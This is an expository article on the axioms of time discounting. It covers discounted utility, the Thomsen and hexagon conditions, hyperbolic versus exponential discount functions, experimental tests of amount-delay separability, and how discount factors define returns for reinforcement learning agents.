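# Axioms of time discounting for AI agents that trade sooner against later rewards

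## Dated rewards, reward streams and discount factors

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer it takes to arrive. Economists use it to describe how people save, borrow and invest. Designers of AI agents use it to define what an agent should maximize when one action can have effects at many later times. The standard rule in both fields is to multiply each reward by a weight that shrinks by a constant proportion with every period of delay, then add up the results.

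The rule goes back to a five-page article that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1937. Earlier economists had explained impatience by several motives, including the uncertainty of life, the discomfort of self-denial and difficulty imagining future wants. Samuelson's model, which economists call discounted utility, replaced these motives with a single number, the discount rate. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, recount how quickly other economists adopted the model as both a standard for public policy and a description of behavior, although Samuelson had endorsed neither use. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that Samuelson's main aim was to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income, by observing how someone spreads spending over a period and inferring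 their utility function from it. The discounted sum was a step in that procedure, and Samuelson called the assumption that anyone maximizes it "completely arbitrary".

This left open what conditions a person's choices must meet for the rule to describe them. The economist Tjalling Koopmans took up that question in 1960. Answering it requires some terms from preference theory.

### Preferences and the values that represent them

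A preference relation records whether an agent likes one option, A, at least as much as another, B. If the agent also likes B at least as much as A, it is indifferent between them. If it likes A at least as much as B but not the reverse, it strictly prefers A. The relation is complete if it covers every pair of options. It is transitive if an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Indifference is different from having no view. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana. That person's preferences are complete over the pair, whereas a person who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare violates completeness.

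A value function assigns a number to every option. It represents an agent's preferences if, for any options A and B, A's number is at least as high as B's exactly when the agent likes A at least as much as B. Only the order of the numbers matters. If an agent ranks three options from worst to best, the values 1, 2 and 3 represent the ranking, and so do 1, 4 and 9. Two formulas that look different can therefore represent the same preferences.

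In this literature, an axiom is usually a condition on choices that an observer can test. For example, an agent that strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A violates transitivity, regardless of how it works internally. In *Revealed time preference*, Dziewulski works out the exact conditions under which a finite set of choices between sooner and later rewards fits the common versions of discounted utility. Continuity axioms are an exception, because no finite set of choices can contradict them. They rule out sudden jumps in the ranking when an option changes very slightly, and mathematicians include them to make the proofs work.

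A representation theorem is a proof that any preferences satisfying a given list of axioms have a value function of a given form. Many of these theorems, including Koopmans's, also hold in reverse, so preferences that violate even one axiom cannot have a value function of that form. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains that Samuelson started from the utility of each moment and added these utilities up, while Koopmans started from preferences over entire consumption paths and derived both the utility function and the discount factor from them.

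### Single rewards and streams of rewards

A dated reward, written (x, t), is a single reward of amount x that arrives at time t. It is the simplest option an agent can compare. With amounts in dollars and time in days, (100, 30) is $100 in 30 days. *Choice Over Time* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) sets out the theorems that Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein proved for such options in 1982. If an agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and it prefers more to less and sooner to later, then a value function represents those preferences. The function rises with the amount and falls with the delay, but its shape is otherwise unrestricted.

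A further axiom gives the utility function for dated rewards the form D(t)u(x), where the discount function D(t) is the weight for a delay of t and u(x) is the value of the amount x. This property is called amount-delay separability, and "separable" means only this for dated rewards. When amounts can vary continuously, the axiom is the Thomsen condition, of which the hexagon condition is a special case. If the agent's preferences also satisfy stationarity, meaning that adding the same delay to both options doesn't change which one it prefers, D(t) can take the form γ^t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the constant ratio of each period's weight to the previous period's.

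Choices between dated rewards do not determine gamma, so they don't justify reading it as a measure of patience. Manzini and Mariotti stress that one may pick any gamma between 0 and 1 and then adjust u to match. Suppose one agent values (x, t) at 0.9^t × x and another values it at 0.81^t × x². The second value is always the square of the first, so the two agents make identical choices, although their discount factors appear to be 0.9 and 0.81. For positive rewards, taking logarithms turns the product D(t)u(x) into the sum of log D(t) and log u(x) without changing any ranking, so the multiplicative and additive rules produce the same choices between dated rewards.

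A reward stream is a sequence with one reward for each period, (x1, x2, x3, ...). Discounted utility gives it the value

u(x1) + γu(x2) + γ²u(x3) + ...

The first reward has no delay, so it keeps its full weight. The stream's value is additively separable because it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one period's reward. Additive separability does not restrict the weights, so D(0)u(x1) + D(1)u(x2) + D(2)u(x3) + ... is additively separable for any discount function D.

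For streams, the axioms determine gamma uniquely, and they determine u apart from the choice of its zero and unit. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) proved this in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, which also repaired several technical faults in Koopmans's analysis. Squaring both the rewards and the discount factor leaves the ranking of single dated rewards unchanged, but it can change the ranking of streams. Compare the streams (1, 1) and (1.5, 0). An agent that adds x1 and 0.9 × x2 values them at 1.9 and 1.5 and takes the first. An agent that adds x1² and 0.81 × x2² values them at 1.81 and 2.25 and takes the second.

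The same example shows a limit of experiments. A dated reward is a stream that is zero in every period but one, so a test that offers only dated rewards can support or refute D(t)u(x), but it cannot show how an agent combines rewards from different periods, including whether it adds their discounted utilities.

### Reinforcement learning and histories

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with numerical rewards. The agent observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. As this cycle repeats many times, the agent adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time.

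The agent is supposed to maximize the return, which is the discounted sum of the rewards from the present step onward. If the rewards are 1, 0 and 10 and the discount factor gamma is 0.9, the return is 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.1. One can also work backward. The last reward is worth 10 when it arrives, so the last two steps are worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and all three are worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. An agent with this gamma would narrowly prefer the sequence to an immediate reward of 9. With a gamma of 0.8, the return drops to 7.4 and the agent would take the immediate 9.

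Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end, as *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted sum of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) calls 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. In practice designers set γ close to 1, according to *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026), and often treat it as a tuning parameter.

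A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may be random, and it may depend on everything that has happened so far.

In reinforcement learning, "value function" means the expected return from a given starting state under a given policy, which is narrower than its meaning in the theory of preferences. If the final reward of 10 in the example arrives only half the time, the value of the starting state is the average of 9.1 and 1, or 5.05.

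A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of the environment, consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. The reward in the standard model likewise depends only on the latest step. Chi and colleagues note that if there are finitely many states and actions, at least one policy achieves the highest possible value from every state without using any information about the past.

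Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes economists as trying to recover an unknown objective from behavior, while engineers take the objective as given and look for a policy that achieves it. Economists can use the axioms to check whether a discounted sum fits people's choices, and engineers can use them to find out which goals a discounted sum can express.

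The engineer's question requires a richer object of choice than a stream of rewards, because the designer has yet to specify the rewards. Bowling and colleagues therefore begin with histories, which are sequences of observations and actions with no rewards attached. An agent can seldom choose a history directly, because there is usually chance in the environment or in the policy. When it chooses a policy, it chooses a lottery over histories, which is a list of possible histories with a probability for each.

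Choices between lotteries also show how strong a preference is. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) considers an agent that prefers x to y and y to z. This ranking doesn't determine whether the agent would choose y for certain or an even chance of x or z, because that also depends on how much better x is than y. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published axioms under which an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Applied to histories, their theorem assigns each complete history a number but imposes no further structure on those numbers.

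Separability for histories is the additional property that the value of a history equals this step's reward plus gamma times the value of the rest. The backward calculation in 9.1 had this recursive form. Both papers let the multiplier vary with what happens at the step, so the constant gamma of ordinary reinforcement learning is a special case. The recursive form is more demanding than a sum over periods, as changing the discount function shows.

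### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

A discount function of the form D(t) = γ^t is exponential. Samuelson's version used a discount rate ρ, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to a rate of about 11 percent per period.

People's stated preferences often fit a different curve. Frederick and colleagues describe a 1981 study in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, which imply average annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. To capture this decline, Richard Herrnstein and James Mazur proposed the hyperbolic function D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. A more general version is D(t) = (1 + at)^(−b/a), which approaches the exponential function e^(−bt) as a shrinks to zero. The simpler quasi-hyperbolic function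 gives an immediate reward a weight of 1 and every later one a weight of βγ^t, where β is a fixed penalty for any delay.

With k set to 1/9, the hyperbolic function agrees with an exponential function of gamma 0.9 over the first period and then separates from it:

| Delay t | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight | Next weight ÷ this weight, exponential | Next weight ÷ this weight, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
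| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.474 | 0.900 | 0.950 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.231 | 0.900 | 0.975 |

The rising ratio in the last column can cause a preference reversal, in which delaying both rewards equally changes their ranking. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. If dollars count at face value, the hyperbolic weights produce this pattern. The $100 is worth 100 against 99 for the $110 in the immediate pair, and 23.1 against 24.8 in the distant pair. The exponential weights favor the $100 both times, by 100 to 99 and by 4.24 to 4.20.

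Hyperbolic discounting still values a stream as a sum over periods. With these weights and rewards at face value, the stream (1, 0, 10) is worth 1 + 0 + 8.18 = 9.18. The recursive form fails, however, because the multiplier on the rest of the stream differs between streams. For (1, 0, 10), the rest is (0, 10), which is worth 9 when evaluated from its own start, so the multiplier would have to be 8.18/9, or 0.909. For (1, 10, 0), the rest is worth 10 and the whole is worth 10, so the multiplier would have to be 0.9. Letting the multiplier depend on the current step would not help, because both streams begin with the same step. A hyperbolic agent can therefore be additively separable and still violate the recursive formula usually assumed in reinforcement learning.

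Some of the human evidence for declining discount rates may reflect choices that no discount function can describe. Frederick and colleagues report an experiment by Daniel Read, published in 2001, that measured discounting over a 24-month interval and over the three eight-month intervals that make it up. Under any discount function, the discounting over the three short intervals should compound to the discounting over the long one. Read found more total discounting when he divided the interval. The rates for the three short intervals were about equal, with no sign of a decline over time.

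## Two-part comparisons and the hexagon condition

A dated reward has two parts, an amount and a delay. A two-period reward stream also has two parts, today's reward and tomorrow's. In both cases, the parts may or may not contribute separately to the option's value. An experimenter can't observe these contributions directly but can find options between which an agent is indifferent, such as $80 now and $100 in a month. The Thomsen condition and the hexagon condition specify how such indifferences must be related if the contributions are separate.

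### Five axioms for dated rewards

The standard axioms for dated rewards come from Fishburn and Rubinstein (1982), in *Time Preference*. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2016), in *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience*, restate them for amounts of zero or more and delays of any length. With ~ standing for indifference, the axioms are:

- Weak order: preferences are complete and transitive.
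- Monotonicity: at any given date, the agent strictly prefers a larger amount to a smaller one.
- Continuity: for any dated reward, the set of options at least as good as it includes its own boundary, and so does the set of options no better than it.
- Impatience: the agent strictly prefers to receive a positive amount sooner, and it doesn't care when it receives zero.
- Separability: suppose the agent is indifferent between (x, t) and (y, s), and also between (y, r) and (z, t). It must then be indifferent between (x, r) and (z, s) too.

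The last axiom is the Thomsen condition applied to dated rewards.

Any agent that values dated rewards by D(t)u(x) must obey it. For such an agent, the two indifferences in the premise are the equations

D(t)u(x) = D(s)u(y)

D(r)u(y) = D(t)u(z)

Multiplying the left sides together and the right sides together gives

D(t)u(x) × D(r)u(y) = D(s)u(y) × D(t)u(z)

Both sides contain D(t) and u(y), which are nonzero for positive rewards, so they cancel and leave D(r)u(x) = D(s)u(z), the required indifference. Fishburn and Rubinstein also proved the converse, that if amounts can vary continuously, the five axioms guarantee a value of this form, with u(0) = 0.

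It is harder to say why an agent ought to satisfy the condition. Manzini and Mariotti try the intuitive argument that if an extra y − x exactly compensates the agent for waiting from t to s, and an extra z − y compensates it for waiting from r to t, then z − x should compensate it for the whole wait from r to s. They do not find this much more convincing than stationarity. One weakness is that the compensations start from different amounts. In the premise, the agent starts the wait from r to t with y, but in the conclusion it starts that wait with x. The argument therefore assumes what is in dispute, that the amount at stake has no effect on how the agent discounts a delay.

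The Thomsen condition is weaker than stationarity. Fishburn and Rubinstein turned to it because they knew of no persuasive psychological case for stationarity. Stationarity implies the Thomsen condition. If (x, t) ~ (y, s) and (y, r) ~ (z, t), then under stationarity, delaying both rewards in the first pair by r gives (x, t + r) ~ (y, s + r), and delaying both rewards in the second pair by s gives (y, r + s) ~ (z, t + s). By transitivity, (x, t + r) ~ (z, t + s). Removing the common delay t from both sides gives (x, r) ~ (z, s).

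### The hexagon

The hexagon condition applies to any options with two parts. Take three levels of the first part, x1, x2 and x3, and three of the second, y1, y2 and y3. The condition is:

if (x2, y1) ~ (x1, y2) and (x3, y1) ~ (x2, y2) ~ (x1, y3), then (x3, y2) ~ (x2, y3).

One can read the hexagon condition as a rule about equal steps. Under its premises, the steps from x1 to x2 and from x2 to x3 are each worth as much as the step from y1 to y2, and the step from y2 to y3 is worth as much as the step from x1 to x2. The agent's choices therefore imply that all four steps are equal in value. An agent at (x2, y2) should then be indifferent between one more step in the first part and one more step in the second.

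The hexagon condition follows from the Thomsen condition and transitivity. Its premises include (x3, y1) ~ (x2, y2) and (x2, y2) ~ (x1, y3), so (x3, y1) ~ (x1, y3) by transitivity. Another premise is (x1, y2) ~ (x2, y1). Across these last two indifferences, x1 and y1 each occur once on the left and once on the right, so they cancel by the Thomsen condition, which leaves (x3, y2) ~ (x2, y3). The Thomsen condition covers more cases because it does not need a midpoint such as (x2, y2) to link (x3, y1) and (x1, y3).

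The condition is named for the hexagon that its options form when the first part is plotted on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis. Six of the seven options surround the seventh, (x2, y2). From (x2, y1), one side follows an indifference curve up and to the left to (x1, y2), the next goes straight up to (x1, y3), and the third goes right to (x2, y3). Two more sides go from (x2, y1) right to (x3, y1) and then up to (x3, y2). The condition requires (x2, y3) and (x3, y2) to lie on the same indifference curve, which forms the sixth side.

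### Debreu's theorem for two parts

*Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu 1959, printed in 1960) uses a result from geometry about three families of curves in a plane. The economist Gérard Debreu credits Gerhard Thomsen with the first proof, for smooth curves, and Wilhelm Blaschke with the general one. In the picture above, the three families are the vertical lines, the horizontal lines and the indifference curves. If every hexagon closes, one can stretch and compress the two axes until all the indifference curves become parallel straight lines. If f(x) is the new position of x and g(y) the new position of y, each indifference curve consists of the options with the same total f(x) + g(y), so the new scales give the additive value.

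According to Wakker (1991), *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, the theorem assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that both parts matter to the agent. The levels of each part must form a connected range, with no gaps, and the agent's ranking of levels in one part must not depend on the level of the other. Under these assumptions, an additive value f(x) + g(y) exists if and only if the hexagon condition holds. f and g are then unique, apart from their zero points and a common unit.

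The assumption about ranking levels is very weak when there are only two parts. An agent that always wants more today and more tomorrow satisfies it, however strongly today's reward affects the value of tomorrow's. Debreu therefore had to add the hexagon condition for two parts. With three or more parts, a stronger form of independence can be enough without the hexagon condition.

*Timescale standard to discriminate between hyperbolic and exponential discounting* (Matsushita, 2022) states that Fishburn and Rubinstein used Debreu's results to derive D(t)u(x). Logarithms connect those results to this formula by turning the product into a sum. A reward of zero needs separate treatment because zero has no logarithm. When both parts vary continuously, the hexagon condition and the Thomsen condition are equivalent. If every hexagon closes, an additive value exists, and every additive value satisfies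 the Thomsen condition.

If the levels come in indivisible steps, the hexagon condition may be unnecessary. Wakker proves this for preferences that satisfy restricted solvability, which means that if one level of a part makes an option better than another option and a second level makes it worse, some level in between makes the two equally good. Suppose both parts come in whole units and the agent prefers more to less. If it strictly preferred (4, 5) to (3, 6), solvability would require a level between 3 and 4 that makes the first option exactly as good as (3, 6), but there is no such level. If it strictly preferred (3, 6), there would have to be a level between 5 and 6. The agent must therefore be indifferent between the two. The same reasoning applies to every such pair, so every step has the same value and an additive value exists. However, solvability is a strong assumption in this setting,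 because someone choosing between whole-dollar amounts may well have no exact indifferences.

### Preferences that fail

Suppose an agent values a reward of x today and y tomorrow at

U = x + y + x²y

More is always better on either day, but tomorrow's reward counts for more after a large reward today. These are the values for rewards of 0, 1 and 3:

| Today's reward | 0 tomorrow | 1 tomorrow | 3 tomorrow |
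|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 13 | 33 |

Every premise of the hexagon condition holds. The options (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both worth 1, while (3, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 3) are all worth 3. The condition therefore requires indifference between (3, 1) and (1, 3), but the agent values them at 13 and 7. Any rescaling of U that represents the same preferences must also put (3, 1) above (1, 3), so no additive value exists for this agent.

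The hexagon condition can hold even when the utility formula contains an interaction between the two days. Replacing x²y with xy gives U = x + y + xy. The premises still hold with the same levels, and (3, 1) and (1, 3) are now both worth 7. The preferences are additive despite the cross term, because 1 + U equals (1 + x)(1 + y), whose logarithm is log(1 + x) + log(1 + y).

For amounts and delays, consider an agent that values a dated reward at

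V = x²/(x + t)

This equals x multiplied by 1/(1 + t/x), a hyperbolic weight whose steepness depends on the amount. A reward of 10 loses half its value after 10 periods, and a reward of 5 does so after 5. The agent satisfies the first four Fishburn-Rubinstein axioms, since V rises with the amount and falls with the delay. The table shows the Thomsen condition applied to this agent and to one with the ordinary hyperbolic value x/(1 + 0.1t), which discounts all amounts alike.

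| Comparison | Ordinary hyperbolic | V = x²/(x + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Amount now that equals 10 at delay 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Amount at delay 10 that equals 5 at delay 5 | 6.67 | 6.40 |
| Amount now that should equal 10 at delay 5 | 6.67 | 6.40 |
| Amount now that does equal 10 at delay 5 | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The first two rows are the premises, and the third follows from them by the Thomsen condition. The hyperbolic agent passes, but the other agent fails because 10 at delay 5 is worth 6.67 now instead of 6.40.

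The hyperbolic agent satisfies the Thomsen condition even though its discount rate falls with delay. It is indifferent between 10 at delay 10 and 5 now, but if both rewards come 10 periods later it prefers the 10, by 3.33 to 2.5, which violates stationarity. Any agent with a value D(t)u(x) in which D is not exponential also satisfies the Thomsen condition and violates stationarity. The Thomsen and hexagon conditions test whether amount and delay contribute separately, not whether the discount rate is constant.

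### Why single rewards do not reveal the discount factor

As the previous section noted, choices between dated rewards that satisfy stationarity and the first four axioms fit any discount factor between 0 and 1, as long as one adjusts u to match. The lecture slides *Intertemporal preferences* prove this by constructing u step by step.

Suppose an agent is always indifferent between an amount one period away and half that amount now. By stationarity, $100 in two periods is as good as $50 in one, which is as good as $25 now. If we choose a discount factor of 0.9 and set the utility u(100) to 1, then u(50) must be 0.9, because $50 now is as good as $100 a period away. Likewise, u(25) must be 0.81 and u(12.5) must be 0.729. Between $50 and $100, u can follow any continuous rising curve from 0.9 to 1. Multiplying that curve by 0.9 gives the values between $25 and $50, and repeating this step gives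 the values for smaller amounts. The resulting utility function, with the discount factor of 0.9, reproduces every choice the agent makes among amounts up to $100 with delays of whole periods. With a discount factor of 0.5, u(50) would be 0.5 and u(25) would be 0.25, and u could be a straight line.

The curve between $50 and $100 can take any shape only because the delays are whole periods. Manzini and Mariotti state that once gamma is fixed, u is unique except for its unit. Ok and Masatlioglu (2003) point out in *A General Theory of Time Preferences* that when time is discrete, the exponential model leaves u arbitrary over a whole interval of amounts. If delays vary continuously and the discount factor is 0.9, this agent's u must be u(x) = (x/100)^0.152 or a multiple of it.

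A higher discount factor therefore does not always mean more patience. Compare the agent above, described with a gamma of 0.9, with a second agent that has a gamma of 0.6 and counts dollars at face value. The first agent would accept $50 now in place of $100 in one period, while the second would require at least $60, so the first is more averse to delay despite its higher gamma. Manzini and Mariotti report that Jean-Pierre Benoît and Efe Ok worked out a way to compare aversion to delay directly from choices, which avoids this problem.

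The more general form D(t)u(x) has the same ambiguity. Raising both functions to the same positive power, such as squaring them as in the previous section's example, leaves every choice between dated rewards unchanged. Anchugina and colleagues' claim that u and D are each unique apart from multiplication by a constant is therefore too strong. A power of an exponential function is still exponential, and a power of a hyperbolic function still has a declining discount rate, so choices between single rewards can show whether an agent discounts at a constant rate, but not what the rate is.

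### Testing amount-delay separability in people

In many experiments, people seem more patient about large amounts than small ones. Economists call this the magnitude effect. The agent with V = x²/(x + t) shows this effect and violates the Thomsen condition. But the effect alone does not prove a violation, because a curved utility function can also produce it.

Suppose someone multiplies the utility of any reward a year away by 0.8 and has the utility function u(x) = x + x²/100. This person is indifferent between $10 now and $12.25 in a year, and between $100 now and about $115.83 in a year. An experimenter who assumed that utility is proportional to dollars would calculate annual discount rates of about 22 percent for the small amount and 16 percent for the large one, even though the person's choices fit D(t)u(x) exactly.

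Ericson and Noor (2022), in *Delay Functions as the Foundation of Time Preference*, designed an experiment that does not require an estimate of u. They fixed two amounts and varied the date of the larger one, whereas the usual method fixes two dates and looks for the amount that makes a person indifferent. For example, they looked for the date at which $100 would be as good as $50 in five weeks. A delay function records this matching date for each smaller amount and each date at which it might arrive.

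Separable discounting constrains these functions. Suppose a person is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in 10 weeks. Under exponential discounting, delaying the $50 by any number of weeks moves the matching date of the $100 by the same number. If the person instead has the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + 0.1t) and counts dollars at face value, each week added to the $50 moves the matching date by two weeks, so $50 in 10 weeks matches $100 in 30 weeks. If $80 replaces the $50, the same person's matching date starts at 2.5 weeks and moves by 1.25 weeks for each week of delay. In general, if b is the matching date when the smaller amount is paid now, and a is the number of weeks that date moves for each week of delay, separability requires a = 1 + kb, with the same k for every amount. For exponential discounting, k is zero. Ericson and Noor also fitted versions that allow for distorted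 time perception, which bends the lines but leaves an equivalent restriction to test.

The participants were 100 adults aged 18 to 65, recruited through an online panel designed to resemble the US population in age, gender and income. Each person completed 30 lists of choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a later $100. The smaller reward was $50, $60, $70, $80 or $90, available on one of six dates from today to 24 weeks away, and the $100 came 1 to 68 weeks after that date. One participant in ten received a reward they had chosen, as an Amazon gift certificate.

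The main analysis included only 40 of the 100 participants. Ericson and Noor dropped 26 people who switched back and forth within a list, since no discounting model can explain such answers. They dropped another 34 who waited for the $100 at every delay offered on at least one list, since their point of indifference could not be found from that list. Excluding this second group means the results describe relatively impatient people.

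When Ericson and Noor assumed separability and no distortion of time, most of the 40 people looked like exponential discounters. The median k was practically zero, and for 75 percent of them k was not statistically distinguishable from zero. When each amount could have its own slope, the separable model failed a statistical test at the 5 percent level for 68 percent of the group, or about 27 people. The separable model still failed for 70 percent when it allowed for distorted time perception. Under a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, a separable model scored best for only 18 percent of the group.

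The individual tests use only 30 answers per person to fit up to 11 parameters, so they can reject a model too often. But the penalized criterion supports the same conclusion, as did an earlier pilot with different participants and no payments tied to their choices. The share consistent with separability was also similar when Ericson and Noor brought back some of the patient participants. They conclude that discounting measured with small sums may not apply to large decisions such as saving for retirement.

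They also show that an agent with hyperbolic discounting makes the same choices between dated rewards as one with exponential discounting whose rate depends on the amount. The hyperbolic person above, who matches $50 now with $100 in 10 weeks, behaves like someone who discounts $50 at twice the rate they apply to $100. Discount rates that differ by amount are therefore a poor definition of non-separability. Choices are non-separable when no pair of functions D and u can explain them, and the restriction on the slopes tests for this.

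### Discounting without transitivity

Ericson and Noor assumed transitive preferences. Ok and Masatlioglu drop that assumption, and their model is the main alternative to D(t)u(x) for dated rewards. In their model, an agent likes (x, t) at least as much as (y, s) when

U(x) ≥ U(y) + φ(s, t)

The number φ(s, t) measures the effect of the difference in dates. It is zero when the dates are the same and changes sign when they are swapped. Manzini and Mariotti describe the equivalent multiplicative form, called relative discounting, in which the agent compares u(x) with δ(s, t)u(y). When s is later than t, δ(s, t) is the weight on the later reward, and it depends on both dates. Ordinary discounting is the special case δ(s, t) = D(s)/D(t), where the weights always compound, so the weight for a two-week wait is the product of the weights for its two weeks.

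Weights that don't compound can produce cycles of preference. Ok and Masatlioglu describe someone who prefers $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today. If dollars count at face value, weights of 0.9 for either single week and 0.35 for the full two weeks would produce all three choices. The $250 is worth 87.5 when compared with $100 today, but 225 when compared with $200 next week. Ok and Masatlioglu see nothing very odd in someone who will wait one more week for an extra $50 but won't wait two weeks for an extra $150.

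They also draw on Ariel Rubinstein's suggestion that people simplify such comparisons. If two dates seem similar, people look only at the amounts, and if two amounts seem similar, they look only at the dates. People might then ignore a delay of one week but give a lot of weight to a delay of several weeks.

In Daniel Read's experiment, described in the previous section, the weights departed from compounding in the opposite direction: people discounted more in total when Read divided the interval. Ok and Masatlioglu's draft misstates the direction of this finding, but their model can accommodate it. Suppose a person's weight is 0.8 for either single week and 0.75 for two weeks, instead of the 0.64 that compounding would give. That person prefers $70 today to $85 in a week, $85 in a week to $100 in two weeks, and $100 in two weeks to $70 today.

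With this flexibility, a dated reward no longer has a value of its own. An agent with cyclic preferences can choose between any two options, but it has no best choice when it faces all the options in a cycle at once. Manzini and Mariotti consider violations of order more striking than violations of stationarity, because order is central to what economists mean by rational choice. Ok and Masatlioglu do exclude cycles that involve only two dates, since the passage of time cannot justify those.

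Ok and Masatlioglu's model still requires the agent to discount all amounts alike. One of their axioms states this without relying on transitivity. Suppose an agent is indifferent between $10 now and $20 tomorrow, and between $30 now and $70 tomorrow. If $20 at one date is as good as $70 at another, then $10 at the first date must be as good as $30 at the second. Agents that discount large amounts less generally violate this axiom. Ok and Masatlioglu note that the axiom is stronger than the hexagon condition, and that the axiom and the Thomsen condition don't imply each other.

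This allows another interpretation of the delay-function experiment. The larger reward was $100 on every list, so each answer shows only how someone weighed $100 at one date against a smaller amount at another. As long as a person's delay curves for the five amounts do not cross, all of that person's answers can be reproduced by weights that depend only on the pair of dates, not on the amounts. The experiment is strong evidence against D(t)u(x) in this group, but it cannot show whether D(t)u(x) fails because discounting varies with the amount or because the weights do not compound. Varying the larger reward as well would help distinguish these explanations.

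The hexagon condition alone cannot detect such weights. With weights of 0.8 for each single week and 0.75 for two weeks, a person is indifferent between $100 in two weeks and $80 in one week, between $80 in one week and $64 now, and between $80 in two weeks and $64 in one week. These are the premises of a hexagon, and its conclusion, that $100 in one week is as good as $80 now, also holds. But when the person compares $100 in two weeks directly with $64 now, they prefer the $100, because its discounted value is $75. A hexagon test of a person or a language model therefore needs to include that direct comparison.

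## Streams of three or more rewards and separability across periods

A third period makes it possible to detect interactions between rewards with a simpler kind of comparison than the hexagon condition, which Debreu needed when there were only two periods.

A reward that two options share can reverse an agent's ranking of them. The agent from the previous section values rewards of x and y on two days at x + y + x²y. If a third day's reward z counts at face value, the total is x + y + x²y + z. When the second day brings nothing, the agent prefers 2 on the third day (value 2) to 1 on the first (value 1). When the second day brings 3 under both options, it prefers 1 on the first day (value 7) to 2 on the third (value 5).

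### Joint independence

A set of periods is separable if the agent's ranking of two streams that differ only in those periods doesn't depend on the rewards the streams share in the other periods. Joint independence requires every set of periods to be separable. For the agent above, the first two days together are separable, because the agent just adds the third day's reward to their value, but the first and third days together are not.

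Joint independence implies the hexagon condition if at least three periods matter and rewards vary continuously. As in the previous section, let x1, x2 and x3 be three possible rewards on the first day, and y1, y2 and y3 three possible rewards on the second. The hexagon's premises include (x2, y1) ~ (x1, y2) and (x3, y1) ~ (x1, y3). Now use the third day as a measuring rod. Start from some third-day reward z1 and find a reward z2 such that moving from z1 to z2 is worth as much as moving from x1 to x2. By the first premise, it is also worth as much as moving from y1 to y2. Then

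(x3, y2, z1) ~ (x3, y1, z2) ~ (x1, y3, z2) ~ (x2, y3, z1)

The first indifference exchanges a step on the second day for a step on the third. By joint independence, the agent is indifferent to this exchange whatever the first-day reward is. The second is the other premise, with z2 as the third-day reward in both options. The third exchanges the step on the third day for a step on the first. The two ends of the chain have the same third-day reward, so (x3, y2) ~ (x2, y3), and the hexagon closes. If no third-day reward is large enough to match the step, the argument still works for smaller hexagons, and continuity extends the result to larger ones.

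Debreu's theorem for three or more periods therefore doesn't need the hexagon condition as a separate axiom. If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, amounts vary without gaps and at least three periods matter, then joint independence holds exactly when the value of a stream has the form

V1(x1) + V2(x2) + ... + Vn(xn)

Checking joint independence directly would be laborious, since 30 periods form more than a billion sets. In 1968 the economist William Gorman showed that if two separable sets overlap, their union, their overlap and the parts outside the overlap are separable too. Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues (2015), in *Discounted Utility and Present Value*, use this result to show that it is enough to check each pair of today and one later period, which makes 29 pairs for 30 periods.

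They also turn the condition into a question that people can readily answer. The present value of an extra payment is the extra amount today that would be equally good. Suppose an agent already expects 100 on each of three days and values streams at √x1 + 0.9√x2 + 0.81√x3. An extra 44 on the third day raises the total by 0.81 × (12 − 10) = 1.62. An extra 35.02 today raises it by the same amount, because √135.02 is about 11.62. That present value stays at 35.02 if the second day's payment rises to 400 or falls to zero. An experimenter can ask for the present value of the same payment several times, varying the payments on the other days, and use an ordinary regression to check whether those payments affect the answer.

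### Sums with and without a common utility function

Debreu's theorem allows a different function for every period, which is weaker than what most people mean by discounting. There are two stronger forms:

| Form of the value | What periods have in common | Example for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Any sum of period functions | Nothing | √x1 + x2 + log(1 + x3) |
| Common utility with weights D(t) | The utility function u | √x1 + 0.9√x2 + 0.85√x3 |
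| Constant discounting | u and the ratio of successive weights | √x1 + 0.9√x2 + 0.81√x3 |

In the first example, the agent's discount for the second day is not well defined. A reward of 1 is worth the same on either of the first two days, but a reward of 4 is worth twice as much on the second day as on the first. The agent's tastes differ between days, and we cannot distinguish that difference from an effect of delay by observing its choices.

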